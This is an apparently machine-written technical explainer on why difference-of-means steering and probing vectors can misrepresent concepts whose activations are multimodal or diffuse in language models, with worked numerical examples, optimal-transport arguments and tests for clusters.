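# How mean-difference steering and probing vectors misrepresent multimodal concept representations

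## Concept directions in activation space

A concept vector is a list of numbers that represents one idea, such as truthfulness, refusal or positive sentiment, inside a neural network. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, use these vectors in large language models to detect whether the idea is present while the model processes a text (probing) and to push the model toward or away from the idea (steering). Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) call these uses measurement and intervention in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*.

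Researchers usually compute a concept vector by collecting texts that show the concept and texts that do not, recording the model's internal state on each, and subtracting the average state for the second set from the average for the first. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes this difference of means as the most widely used way to obtain a steering vector. The method takes little compute and often works, but it can mislead when the internal states that go with a concept form several separate groups or scatter widely around their average.

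### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes two steps in each layer. First, an attention block, which moves information between tokens, takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Then a small feed-forward network takes its input from the updated stream and adds its own output. At any depth, the stream at one token equals that token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. After the last layer, a final matrix converts this total into a score for each possible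 next token.

An activation, or hidden state, is the value of this total at one layer for one token. Researchers often record it at the last token of a text, where the model can draw on everything that came before. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that using the last token separated examples with and without a concept better than taking the maximum over all tokens in all three of their models.

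An activation in GPT-2-XL consists of 1,600 numbers, and one in Gemma 3 27B consists of 5,376. Each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and texts that the model processes in similar ways produce nearby points. Single coordinates have no special status in this space. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for concepts as directions in the space.

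### The linear representation hypothesis

The assumption behind this search is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gave the idea its current form. If features have strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and directions $W_1, W_2, \dots$, the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. Earlier evidence came from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". An activation space can hold more features than it has dimensions if the directions are nearly perpendicular and few features are active at once. There is still some interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others.

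Under this hypothesis, switching a concept on means adding the same vector whatever the rest of the text is about. This does not hold for every concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral, which undermines the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute because it allows for features that are not directions.

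How well a linear probe can detect a concept depends heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. One of the survey's examples is a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations reached only 62–75% accuracy when classifying discs as black or white, but 99% when classifying them as "my disc" or "your disc". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only for a named model, layer, feature and dataset. Many papers don't specify these and simply assume linearity to justify their methods. The phrase "linear representation" appeared in 11 new papers in 2023 and in 447 in 2025.

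### The difference of means and its two uses

Suppose a researcher has $N$ activations $h_i^+$ from texts with the concept and $M$ activations $h_j^-$ from texts without it. The difference of means is

$$v = \mu_1 - \mu_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^+ - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h_j^-.$$

The two groups can differ in size. If the texts come in matched pairs, averaging the difference within each pair gives the same vector.

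For example, suppose each activation has two numbers. The texts with the concept give (4, 1) and (6, 3), and the texts without it give (1, 2) and (3, 0). Averaging each coordinate within a group gives means of (5, 2) and (2, 1), so $v$ = (5, 2) − (2, 1) = (3, 1).

Steering replaces an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model is running, and the remaining layers continue from there. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes away from the concept. With $v = (3, 1)$ and $\alpha = 1$, the activation (1, 2) moves to (4, 3). Every activation moves by the same amount in the same direction. A stronger push also disturbs more than the intended concept, so Sadeghi and Becker compare steering directions at an equal side effect, measured as the change in the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences.

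Probing takes the dot product of the vector and an activation by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. The activation (4, 1) scores 4×3 + 1×1 = 13, and (6, 3) scores 21, while the two activations without the concept score 5 and 9. A threshold of 12, halfway between the average scores of the two groups, classifies all four correctly.

The common alternative to a difference-of-means probe is a trained linear classifier, such as logistic regression, which adjusts its direction until its predictions fit the labels. The result can differ from $v$ because detecting a concept and adding it can require different vectors, as *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose that "cat" adds (1, 0) to an activation and "happy" adds (1, 1). If happy texts are equally common with and without cats, the difference of means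 for "cat" is (1, 0), which is the right vector to add. As a probe, it gives false alarms because a happy text without a cat also scores 1. The vector (1, −1) scores 1 on "cat" and 0 on "happy", so it detects cats without these false alarms, but adding it to an activation would insert two units of "cat" and remove one of "happy".

### Origins of concept vectors

Concept vectors became a named method in work on image classifiers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether a network relies on stripes to recognize zebras. They collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, trained a linear classifier to tell their activations apart, and took the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the "concept activation vector", which was therefore a trained direction rather than a difference of means. For each zebra picture,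 they calculated whether a tiny step along this vector would raise the network's zebra score, and they reported the share of pictures for which it would. Since any random set of pictures also yields some vector, they repeated the training, typically 500 times, and discarded concepts whose results were not consistent.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes activation addition, a method that directly shifts a language model's activations along a vector as it processes text. One such vector was the activation for the prompt "Love" minus the activation for "Hate", and a multiple of it was added while the model processed other text. Earlier work on image generators had produced smiles by shifting activations along one direction. Adding a "weddings" vector to GPT-2-XL at the best layer raised the share of completions with wedding-related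 text from about 2% to more than 90%.

A vector computed from one pair of prompts also includes any unrelated differences between them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) reduced this noise in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* by averaging the vectors from hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in each pair contained the same two-option question and differed only in the final answer letter, which matched the target behaviour in one prompt and the opposite behaviour in the other. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) therefore steers with a difference of means.

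Steering worked well for most behaviours, but its effect varied between them. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the answer that accepts correction by humans rose from 0.57 without steering to 0.83 with the vector added, and fell to 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the probability fell from 0.63 to 0.60 with the vector added and to 0.56 with it subtracted.

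### Measuring spread and separation

The mean of a class of activations is its centre, and the covariance matrix describes how the activations vary around it. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one coordinate, which is the average squared distance from that coordinate's mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Each off-diagonal entry is the covariance of two coordinates, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. In the example above, (4, 1) and (6, 3) each lie one unit from their mean in both coordinates, so both variances are 1. The coordinates rise together, so their covariance is +1. For (1, 2) and (3, 0), the variances are also 1, but one coordinate falls as the other rises, so the covariance is −1. The within-class covariance matrix is the average of the two classes' matrices. Here the +1 and −1 cancel,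 so the averaged matrix has zero covariance between the coordinates even though they are correlated within each class.

A Gaussian is a bell-shaped distribution fully described by its mean and covariance. If a Gaussian has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, about 68% of its values fall between 8 and 12. In two dimensions, it forms a single round or elliptical cloud, densest at the mean.

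Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 6/10, or 0.6. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports an average of 0.03 between pairs of concept vectors in Gemma 3 27B, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Vectors for unrelated concepts are therefore close to perpendicular on average, but many individual pairs are not.

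Two further numbers describe how well a probe separates the classes. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random example with the concept scores above a random example without it. If the scores are 9, 6 and 4 with the concept and 5, 2 and 1 without it, the example with the concept scores higher in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average. The discriminability index, d', is the distance between the two class means along a line, divided by the standard deviation of the classes along it. Means of 10 and 4 give a d' of 3 if the standard deviation is 2, or a d' of 1 if it is 6. If both classes are Gaussian with equal spread, these d' values correspond to AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.76.

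### Multimodal and diffuse classes

A class is multimodal if its activations have several separate regions of high density. It is diffuse if its activations spread widely around their mean relative to the distance between the class means. A class can be multimodal, diffuse, both or neither, and the difference of means can be the same in all four cases.

In a sketch of the four possibilities, the "absent" class is a round Gaussian cloud centred on (0, 0), and the table describes the "present" class. All clouds in a row have the same standard deviation, and paired clouds hold equal numbers of examples. The mean of the "present" class is always (6, 0), so the difference of means is also (6, 0). Steering with a multiplier of 1 moves the centre of the "absent" cloud to (6, 0).

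| Case | Centres of the "present" clouds | Standard deviation of each cloud | d' along the vector | Distance from (6, 0) to the nearest "present" centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (6, 0) | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Diffuse | (6, 0) | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Multimodal | (6, 2) and (6, −2) | 0.5 | 12 | 2 |
| Both | (6, 8) and (6, −8) | 2 | 3 | 8 |

When the class is neither multimodal nor diffuse, the picture shows two compact, well-separated discs, and the vector shifts one onto the other. When the class is diffuse, the discs are larger and overlap heavily. The vector still joins their centres, but it predicts little about any single activation, and a probe along it ranks about a quarter of random pairs wrongly. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports both patterns in Llama 2 7B Chat. When projected onto the line through the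 class means, activations formed tight, separate groups for behaviours that steer well and wide, overlapping groups for behaviours that steer badly. Where the spread is greater in some directions than in others, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) can correct the vector for this unevenness.

In the multimodal case, the "present" activations form two small discs, one above the other, with a gap between them. The probe is nearly perfect because both discs lie equally far along the vector. Steering is less exact because it moves a typical "absent" activation into the gap, four standard deviations from the centre of either disc, where the model's own activations almost never lie. Whether this harms the output depends on how the later layers respond, which only experiments can determine.

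Both classes can split in this way. Karlekar and colleagues sketch a case in which harmful and harmless requests each come in two styles, plain and disguised (as role-play, for example). The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests differs between the styles, and the vector from the pooled data matches neither direction. The prompts for contrastive activation addition produce a milder split, by answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the activations for "A" from those for "B", independently of any grouping by behaviour.

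In the case that is both multimodal and diffuse, the discs are larger and much farther apart. The displacement from the "absent" centre to either "present" centre is 10 units long, while the difference of means is 6 units long and has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with each displacement. The d' of 3 does not reveal this, because it measures spread along the vector and the two "present" discs are separated perpendicular to it. The covariance matrix does not reveal it either, because a single Gaussian centred on (6, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and about 8.2 vertically, has the same mean and covariance as the two discs together. That class would be diffuse but not multimodal, and steering would move the "absent" centre to the class's densest point instead of into a gap. A researcher has to examine the individual activations to tell the two classes apart.

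## What the difference of means keeps and discards

The difference of means is an average of displacements. Suppose that each activation without the concept, $h^-$, has a counterpart with the concept, $h^+$, as it does when the texts come in matched pairs. The displacement of a pair is $D = h^+ - h^-$, and its average over all pairs is $v$. If $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over pairs, then

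$$\mathbb{E}\|D\|^2 = \|v\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|D - v\|^2.$$

The first term on the right measures the movement the pairs share, which $v$ reproduces. The second term measures how much the displacements differ from one another, and no single vector can reproduce those differences. For two pairs with displacements (3, 1) and (1, 3), $v$ is (2, 2) and the equation becomes 10 = 8 + 2. The second term can be zero even when a class has several clusters or a wide spread, so neither condition alone makes the vector wrong.

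### When one vector is exact

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, start from an ideal case in which every pair differs by the same vector $v^*$. The difference of means then equals $v^*$ exactly, while other ways of computing a steering vector can fail to recover it. One common alternative takes the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most, but identical differences do not vary, so there is no such direction. A trained classifier may come close to the direction of $v^*$ without recovering its length.

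Researchers often have two sets of unpaired texts, so they need a rule for where to move each activation. Optimal transport chooses, among all the ways of moving one distribution onto another, the one with the lowest average squared distance. Every way has the same average displacement, $v$, because the two distributions fix the two means. By the equation above, the average squared distance is at least $\|v\|^2$, and only a translation by $v$ reaches that minimum. This translation moves the "absent" distribution exactly onto the "present" one whenever the second is a shifted copy of the first, whatever shape they share. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, give the general rule that the lowest average squared distance equals $\|v\|^2$ plus the lowest average squared distance between the two distributions after centring both on zero.

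Two Gaussians with equal covariance are shifted copies of each other, so the least-cost map between them is translation by the difference of means. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, derive this from the formula for any two Gaussians,

$$T(x) = \mu_1 + A(x - \mu_0),$$

where the matrix $A$ reshapes the first covariance into the second. With equal covariances there is nothing to reshape, $A$ is the identity matrix, and $T(x)$ becomes $x + v$. The authors present this as a justification for difference-of-means steering, and also as its weakness, because they think real activations often violate its "underlying unimodality and normality assumptions".

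Translation needs neither assumption. If a class has two clusters, at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and a concept adds (0, 4) to both, the class is bimodal, but the vector (0, 4) is still right for every activation in it. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, remark that multimodal distributions lead to non-linear maps, but this holds only when the clusters move by different displacements.

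The equal-covariance assumption is a more practical worry. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the standard deviations of individual activation coordinates in Gemma 2 2B differ between toxic and non-toxic sentences. Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on toxic text, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 on non-toxic text. A toxic activation at 14 is two standard deviations above its mean. Subtracting the difference of means, 6, moves it to 8, which is four standard deviations above the non-toxic mean, where activations on non-toxic text rarely fall. The optimal transport map between the two Gaussians also halves the activation's distance from the mean, so it moves the activation to 6. The error from subtracting the difference of means occurs even when each class forms a single bell-shaped cluster.

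A translation can match two distributions perfectly without moving each activation to its own counterpart. Suppose the "absent" clusters lie at (0, 0) and (0, 2) and the "present" ones at (6, 0) and (6, 2), all of the same size. Translation by the difference of means, (6, 0), maps the first pair exactly onto the second. But if texts from the cluster at (0, 0) land at (6, 2) once the concept is present, and texts from (0, 2) land at (6, 0), the true displacements are (6, 2) and (6, −2). Unpaired data would look the same if every text had instead moved by (6, 0).

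### The best constant shift

When the displacements differ, $v$ is still the best single vector in one precise sense. Im and Li prove that it minimizes the average squared distance between steered activations and their counterparts. The proof takes one line. For any constant vector $u$,

$$\mathbb{E}\|D - u\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|D - v\|^2 + \|v - u\|^2,$$

because $D - v$ averages to zero and the cross term vanishes. The first term on the right does not depend on $u$, so the sum is smallest when $u = v$.

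The theorem applies to any joint distribution of pairs with finite means, including clustered ones, but it concerns only the best constant, which may still be poor. The remaining error, $\mathbb{E}\|D - v\|^2$, can be almost as large as the error without any steering. Im and Li point out that minimizing the average error does not guarantee the best result for every individual example. The theorem also weights errors of the same length equally in every direction, although a small shift in one direction may strongly affect the model's later layers while a large shift in another barely affects them.

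Im and Li also compared methods by their effect on a model's answers. They steered a 7B Llama chat model on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, applying every method at the same layer and choosing its strength on separate validation questions. The difference of means gave the target answer the highest average probability for all seven behaviours, beating the next-best method by 6 to 25 percentage points. For refusal, it reached 88%, compared with 79% for a trained classifier and 64% for the first principal component of the displacements. These results support the difference of means over other single vectors, but they don't show how much a method could gain by moving different activations differently, because each method tested added a single vector to every activation.

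### The cluster-weighting identity

*One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) proves that the displacements between paired clusters of the two classes, weighted by cluster size, sum to the difference of means $v$ no matter how the clusters are paired. This is because dividing the classes into clusters does not change their means.

To state this exactly, let the "absent" clusters have centres $a_i$ and contain shares $p_i$ of the "absent" examples. Let the "present" clusters have centres $b_j$ and shares $q_j$ of the "present" examples. A pairing is a table of non-negative numbers $\pi_{ij}$, where $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of examples that goes from "absent" cluster $i$ to "present" cluster $j$. Row $i$ of the table must sum to $p_i$, since the whole cluster has to go somewhere, and column $j$ must sum to $q_j$. The displacement of cluster $i$ runs from its centre to the average of the centres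 that it goes to:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{p_i}\sum_j \pi_{ij}\, b_j - a_i.$$

The identity is $\sum_i p_i D_i = v$. To prove it, multiply each displacement by $p_i$, which cancels the fraction, and add up the results:

$$\sum_i p_i D_i = \sum_i \sum_j \pi_{ij}\, b_j - \sum_i p_i a_i.$$

In the double sum, $b_j$ appears once for every "absent" cluster, with a total weight of $\sum_i \pi_{ij}$. This is the sum of column $j$, which equals $q_j$, so

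$$\sum_i p_i D_i = \sum_j q_j b_j - \sum_i p_i a_i.$$

Each example belongs to exactly one cluster, and each centre is the mean of its cluster. The average of the centres, weighted by cluster size, is therefore the mean of the whole class. The first sum is $\mu_1$, the second is $\mu_0$, and their difference is $v$.

The identity holds for clusters of any shape, provided that no cluster is empty, every centre is the true mean of its cluster, and the weights are the true cluster sizes. The clusters can be well-separated groups or arbitrary slices of one round cloud, so the identity holds whether or not the data are multimodal. As a result, if a method steers each activation by a mixture of cluster displacements and its routing weights equal the cluster sizes, the mixture is still $v$, however elaborate the pairing.

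### Unequal displacements

In the following example, 70% of the "absent" activations lie in a cluster at (0, 0) and 30% in a cluster at (10, 0). The concept moves the larger cluster by (0, 4) and the smaller one by (4, 0), so the "present" clusters lie at (0, 4) and (14, 0). The difference of means is

$$v = 0.7\,(0, 4) + 0.3\,(4, 0) = (1.2,\ 2.8).$$

Subtracting the class means gives the same result, (4.2, 2.8) − (3, 0) = (1.2, 2.8). Pairing the same clusters differently gives very different displacements but the same weighted sum.

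| Pairing | Displacement of the larger cluster | Displacement of the smaller cluster | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cluster goes to its own counterpart | (0, 4) | (4, 0) | (1.2, 2.8) |
| Each cluster divides between both "present" clusters in proportion to their sizes | (4.2, 2.8) | (−5.8, 2.8) | (1.2, 2.8) |
| The smaller cluster goes entirely to (0, 4), and the larger one fills the remaining places | (6, 2.29) | (−10, 4) | (1.2, 2.8) |

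A researcher who has only $v$ cannot tell which row describes the data. In the first row, $v$ has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the larger cluster's displacement and 0.39 with the smaller cluster's. Steering with a multiplier of 1 reduces the larger cluster's distance from its counterpart from 4 units to 1.7, but the smaller cluster's only from 4 to 3.96. The average squared distance falls from 16 to 6.72, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the larger cluster.

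Changing the multiplier cannot fix this. The larger cluster comes closest to its counterpart at a multiplier of about 1.2. The smaller cluster comes closest at about 0.5, but even then it is 3.7 units away. A researcher who tunes the multiplier on a random sample of texts will mostly tune it for the larger cluster.

The direction of $v$ also depends on the researcher's choice of texts. If 30% of the texts were of the first kind and 70% of the second, the vector would be (2.8, 1.2), about 44 degrees away from the original, even though the model and both displacements would be the same. Two teams studying one concept in one model could report different directions because they sampled its subtypes in different proportions.

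A related error appears when the two classes contain the subtypes in different proportions. Suppose the concept adds (0, 4) to both clusters, which is the harmless case, but the "absent" texts split 70:30 between the clusters and the "present" texts split 30:70. The class means are (3, 0) and (7, 4), so $v$ is (4, 4). Half of this vector's squared length comes from the difference between the subtypes rather than the concept. Matched pairs prevent this error because each text and its counterpart have the same subtype, but the earlier error remains because averaging over pairs still mixes (0, 4) with (4, 0).

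Displacements also differ in real models. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) computed 500 displacements for each concept by combining five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions. For some concepts, the prompt pairs gave similar directions on any given question, but that shared direction changed from question to question. They call this variation concept granularity and describe the averaged vector as a poor compromise when granularity is high. Granularity had a moderate negative correlation (−0.46) with a concept's best steering score, but they argue that a useful single direction often exists for high-granularity concepts and takes longer to find. A measure of how much displacements vary does not show whether they form separate clusters or rotate gradually.

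### Cancellation

The displacements can cancel completely. If the "present" activations are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the "absent" ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), in equal numbers, both class means are (0, 0), so the difference of means is the zero vector. Steering with it does nothing, and using it as a probe gives every activation the same score.

No other linear probe ranks these classes better. Along any line through the origin, the two "present" points have opposite scores, and so do the two "absent" points. A random "present" example therefore scores above a random "absent" one exactly half the time, counting ties as half, and the AUROC is 0.5 in every direction. A nonlinear probe can easily detect the concept from the same activations by multiplying the two coordinates, which gives +1 for every "present" activation and −1 for every "absent" one, but the class means contain none of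 this information.

Partial cancellation is harder to notice because it leaves a vector that looks normal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) divides the average length of the individual displacements by the length of their mean. This ratio equals 1 if all the displacements point the same way, grows as they diverge, and has no finite value if they cancel completely. In the example with displacements (0, 4) and (4, 0), each displacement is 4 units long and $v$ is 3.05 units long, so the ratio is 1.31. The directional agreement, which is the average cosine similarity between the displacements and $v$, is 0.76. It is the reciprocal of the ratio whenever all the displacements have the same length, as they do here.

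The same problem arises outside language models. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) applies steering vectors to a network's representation of a particle resonance and notes that the difference of means optimizes only the average response. Large individual responses can cancel in that average, so a small mean effect does not show that an intervention had little effect on each case.

### Spread without clusters

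The difference of means also discards how spread out each class is. Suppose each class is a single Gaussian, the means lie 1 unit apart, and both classes have a standard deviation of 3 along the line between the means. Then d' is 1/3. If we draw one example from each class, the difference between their scores has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.24. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is about 0.59.

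The vector is a weak probe here because it ignores the variation within each class. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* characterizes the difference of means as the direction along which the class means are farthest apart. If the classes all have the same variance in every direction, correcting for the within-class covariance does not help, and no linear probe can do better than 0.59.

Whether $v$ also steers badly depends on whether adding the concept displaces every activation by the same amount, which the two distributions do not show. In one possible model, every activation moves by exactly 1 unit, so $v$ is exact for all of them. In another, an activation's position with the concept is independent of its position without it. The displacements then have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4.24, and 41% of them point backwards. Both models produce the same class means, standard deviations and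 AUROC. Spread within the classes directly harms a probe, but steering is harmed by spread in the displacements, which can only be measured with paired examples.

Spread also makes $v$ harder to estimate. Suppose the true difference is 1 unit long, each class has 100 examples, and activations have 1,600 coordinates, as in GPT-2-XL, each with a standard deviation of 3. The sampling error in each coordinate of $v$ then has a standard deviation of about 0.42. Over 1,600 coordinates, these errors form a random vector about 17 units long, so the estimated vector would be almost perpendicular to the true one. Making the error as short as the true difference would take about 28,800 examples per class. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the figures will differ. More data reduces this sampling error, but not the error from unequal displacements, which remains even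 when the means are known exactly.

### The worst-case argument for editing

In an EleutherAI blog post, Belrose (2023) defends the difference of means without appealing to squared distance. A researcher who labels texts as true or false may mislabel some, and the model may use a slightly different concept than the researcher intended. The researcher therefore wants a steering direction that works for any concept the model might plausibly be using.

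Belrose assumes that the model's own version of the concept is a linear score, $s(x) = \beta \cdot x + c$, with unknown $\beta$ and $c$. The score only has to predict the researcher's labels better than a constant guess would. Belrose measures this with a loss (a penalty for wrong predictions) that must be convex and never increase as the score moves toward the correct label. The usual losses for training classifiers meet both conditions.

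Belrose first shows that $\beta \cdot v$ must be positive for any such score. Suppose it is zero or negative, so that the "present" examples score no higher on average than the "absent" ones. Replacing every score with its class average cannot increase the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot increase it either, because this never lowers the score of a "present" example or raises that of an "absent" one. A constant guess therefore does at least as well as the original score, which contradicts the assumption that the score beats every constant guess.

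Conversely, any $\beta$ with $\beta \cdot v > 0$ beats a constant guess after suitable rescaling and choice of $c$, so the researcher has to allow for all of them. Steering one unit along a direction $u$ changes the score by $\beta \cdot u$. If $u$ points along $v$, this change is positive for every such $\beta$. For any other direction, some such $\beta$ makes the change negative by an arbitrarily large amount. The direction of $v$ is therefore the best choice in the worst case.

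In the example with unequal displacements, where $v$ is (1.2, 2.8), $\beta$ = (5, −2) is a permitted choice because its dot product with $v$ is 6 − 5.6 = 0.4. Steering one unit along $v$ raises this score by 0.13. Steering one unit along (0, 1), which a researcher might prefer because it is the true direction for 70% of the activations, lowers the score by 2.

The guarantee covers only the sign of the change. Steering along $v$ has almost no effect on some permitted scores, because they are nearly perpendicular to it. The worst case also includes scores that a researcher who knew about the clusters would rule out. With $\beta$ = (5, −2), adding the concept to the larger cluster lowers the score by 8, so this score is an odd candidate for the model's version of the concept. Suppose the researcher allows only scores that rise under both displacements, (0, 4) and (4, 0), and sets the length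 of $\beta$ to 1. One unit along $v$ then raises the score by at least 0.39, but one unit along the diagonal (1, 1) raises it by at least 0.71, so the diagonal is the safest direction for a researcher who knows the clusters.

The theorem makes no assumption about the shape of the classes, so it still holds when they are multimodal, but multimodality can make its premises false. If the two class means coincide, as in the cancellation example, no linear score beats a constant guess and the theorem does not apply. If the model computes the concept along different directions in different clusters, no single $\beta$ describes that computation. The argument then applies only within each cluster, where it supports using that cluster's own difference of means.

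A follow-up EleutherAI post states that a similar result holds for erasing a concept, which means editing activations so that a linear probe can no longer detect it. Earlier work by the group had shown that neutralizing the difference-of-means direction is necessary and sufficient to remove all linearly available information about a two-class concept. But nonlinear information can remain. The four points in the cancellation example already have equal class means, so linear erasure would leave them unchanged, and a probe that multiplies the two coordinates would still detect the concept every time.

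## Whether a concept's activations form several clusters

When a class's activations form several clusters, the difference of means is wrong only if the concept displaces those clusters differently. A researcher who suspects that a class is multimodal therefore needs to check both whether the clusters exist and whether their displacements differ. Much of the published evidence concerns only whether the clusters exist.

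### Clustering algorithms and plots

The usual way to look for clusters is k-means. The researcher chooses a number k, and the algorithm places k centres among the activations. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its activations, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The result has k clusters whatever the data look like. For example, if the data follow a single Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, k-means with k = 2 splits them at 0 and puts the centres at about −0.8 and 0.8. The average squared distance to the nearest centre is 64% smaller than the average squared distance to the overall mean, even though the distribution has only one peak.

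Plots can also mislead, because they reduce thousands of dimensions to two. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the activations onto the two perpendicular directions in which they vary most. Projection never moves two points farther apart, so a gap in a PCA plot is also a gap between the sampled activations, but gaps in other directions stay hidden. Another common method, t-SNE, is designed to keep each activation close to its nearest neighbours in the plot. It adjusts its scale to the local density and spreads moderately distant points much farther apart than they were. This can make a single, slightly uneven cluster look like several, and the sizes of the plotted clusters and the distances between them mean little.

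Plots made with UMAP, a method related to t-SNE, should be read with the same caution. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) use UMAP in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* to plot ten concepts from an image generator. They draw an ellipse around each concept's points, but only as a visual aid. They measure overlap in the original activation space, as the share of a concept's activations that lie close to an activation of some related concept. This share is 81% for horses, whose related concepts include donkeys and foals, and 27% for castles.

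### Three tests for separate clusters

For each activation, the silhouette score compares $a$, its average distance to the other activations in its own cluster, with $b$, its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is $b - a$ divided by the larger of $a$ and $b$, so $a = 2$ and $b = 5$ give 0.6. The average over all activations is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and close to 0 for clusters that overlap heavily.

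A high silhouette score does not prove that the clusters are separate. If k-means splits numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 into two halves, the average silhouette is 0.63, although there is no gap between the halves. The score is also undefined for a single cluster, so a researcher who picks the k with the highest score can never conclude that there is only one.

In many dimensions the score has the opposite problem and can be near zero even for well-separated clusters. Suppose two round Gaussian clusters have a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate and their centres are 10 units apart, so they hardly overlap. In one dimension their silhouette is about 0.89. In 4,096 dimensions, two activations from the same cluster are typically 90.5 units apart and two from different clusters 91.1, which gives a silhouette of 0.006. Single distances vary by about 1 unit by chance, so a small sample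 can easily hide the difference. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, so the problem is less extreme, but silhouettes from different spaces still cannot be compared directly.

A second test is to fit a single Gaussian and a mixture of several Gaussians to the same part of the data, then check which model gives the remaining examples a higher probability. The comparison must use held-out examples because a model with more Gaussians can always fit its training data at least as well.

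This test fails when dimensions outnumber examples. A covariance matrix estimated from 280 examples with 4,096 coordinates each has zero variance in at least 3,817 directions, so the Gaussian density, whose formula divides by the variance, is undefined. The researcher must first reduce the number of dimensions or restrict the shape of each covariance matrix, as mixtures of factor analyzers do, and the result may depend on that choice. Even when a mixture fits better than one Gaussian, the data may not have separate peaks. Two equally large Gaussians with the same standard deviation form a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, and a mixture can also fit a single skewed cluster better than one Gaussian does.

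The dip test checks directly for multiple peaks, but it works only on one-dimensional data. For each value, the researcher plots the share of the data below it. If the distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. If it has two, the curve has a flat stretch between two steep ones. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the closest curve with a one-peak shape. If it exceeds, say, 95% of the dips in random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, the researcher rejects the single-peak hypothesis.

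A researcher has to project activations onto a line before applying the test, and the result depends on the line. In the earlier sketch with "present" clouds at (6, 8) and (6, −8), the projection onto the difference of means has one peak, while the projection onto the vertical axis has two. A random line usually fails to separate the clusters, because two centres 10 standard deviations apart in 4,096 dimensions typically differ by only about 0.16 standard deviations along it.

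Searching for a line that reveals clusters is more misleading when there are more dimensions than examples. If a researcher divides 280 activations of noise into any two groups, some direction in a 4,096-dimensional space gives every member of one group a score of exactly 1 and every member of the other a score of −1. The dip test would almost certainly find two peaks in these scores. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the line using half of the examples and running the test on the other half.

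### Comparing displacements between clusters

None of these tests answers the second question, which requires examples both with and without the concept. If the texts come in matched pairs, a researcher can sort the pairs into clusters by their "absent" activations and average the displacements in each cluster. The averages will differ somewhat by chance. To find out how much, the researcher shuffles the cluster labels among the pairs many times and recomputes the averages each time. If the real averages differ from each other more than the averages do in nearly all of the shuffles, the displacement depends on the cluster.

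The size of the difference also matters. In the earlier example with displacements of (0, 4) and (4, 0), variation between the clusters accounted for 6.72 of the average squared length of 16, so the best constant vector leaves 42% of the squared error.

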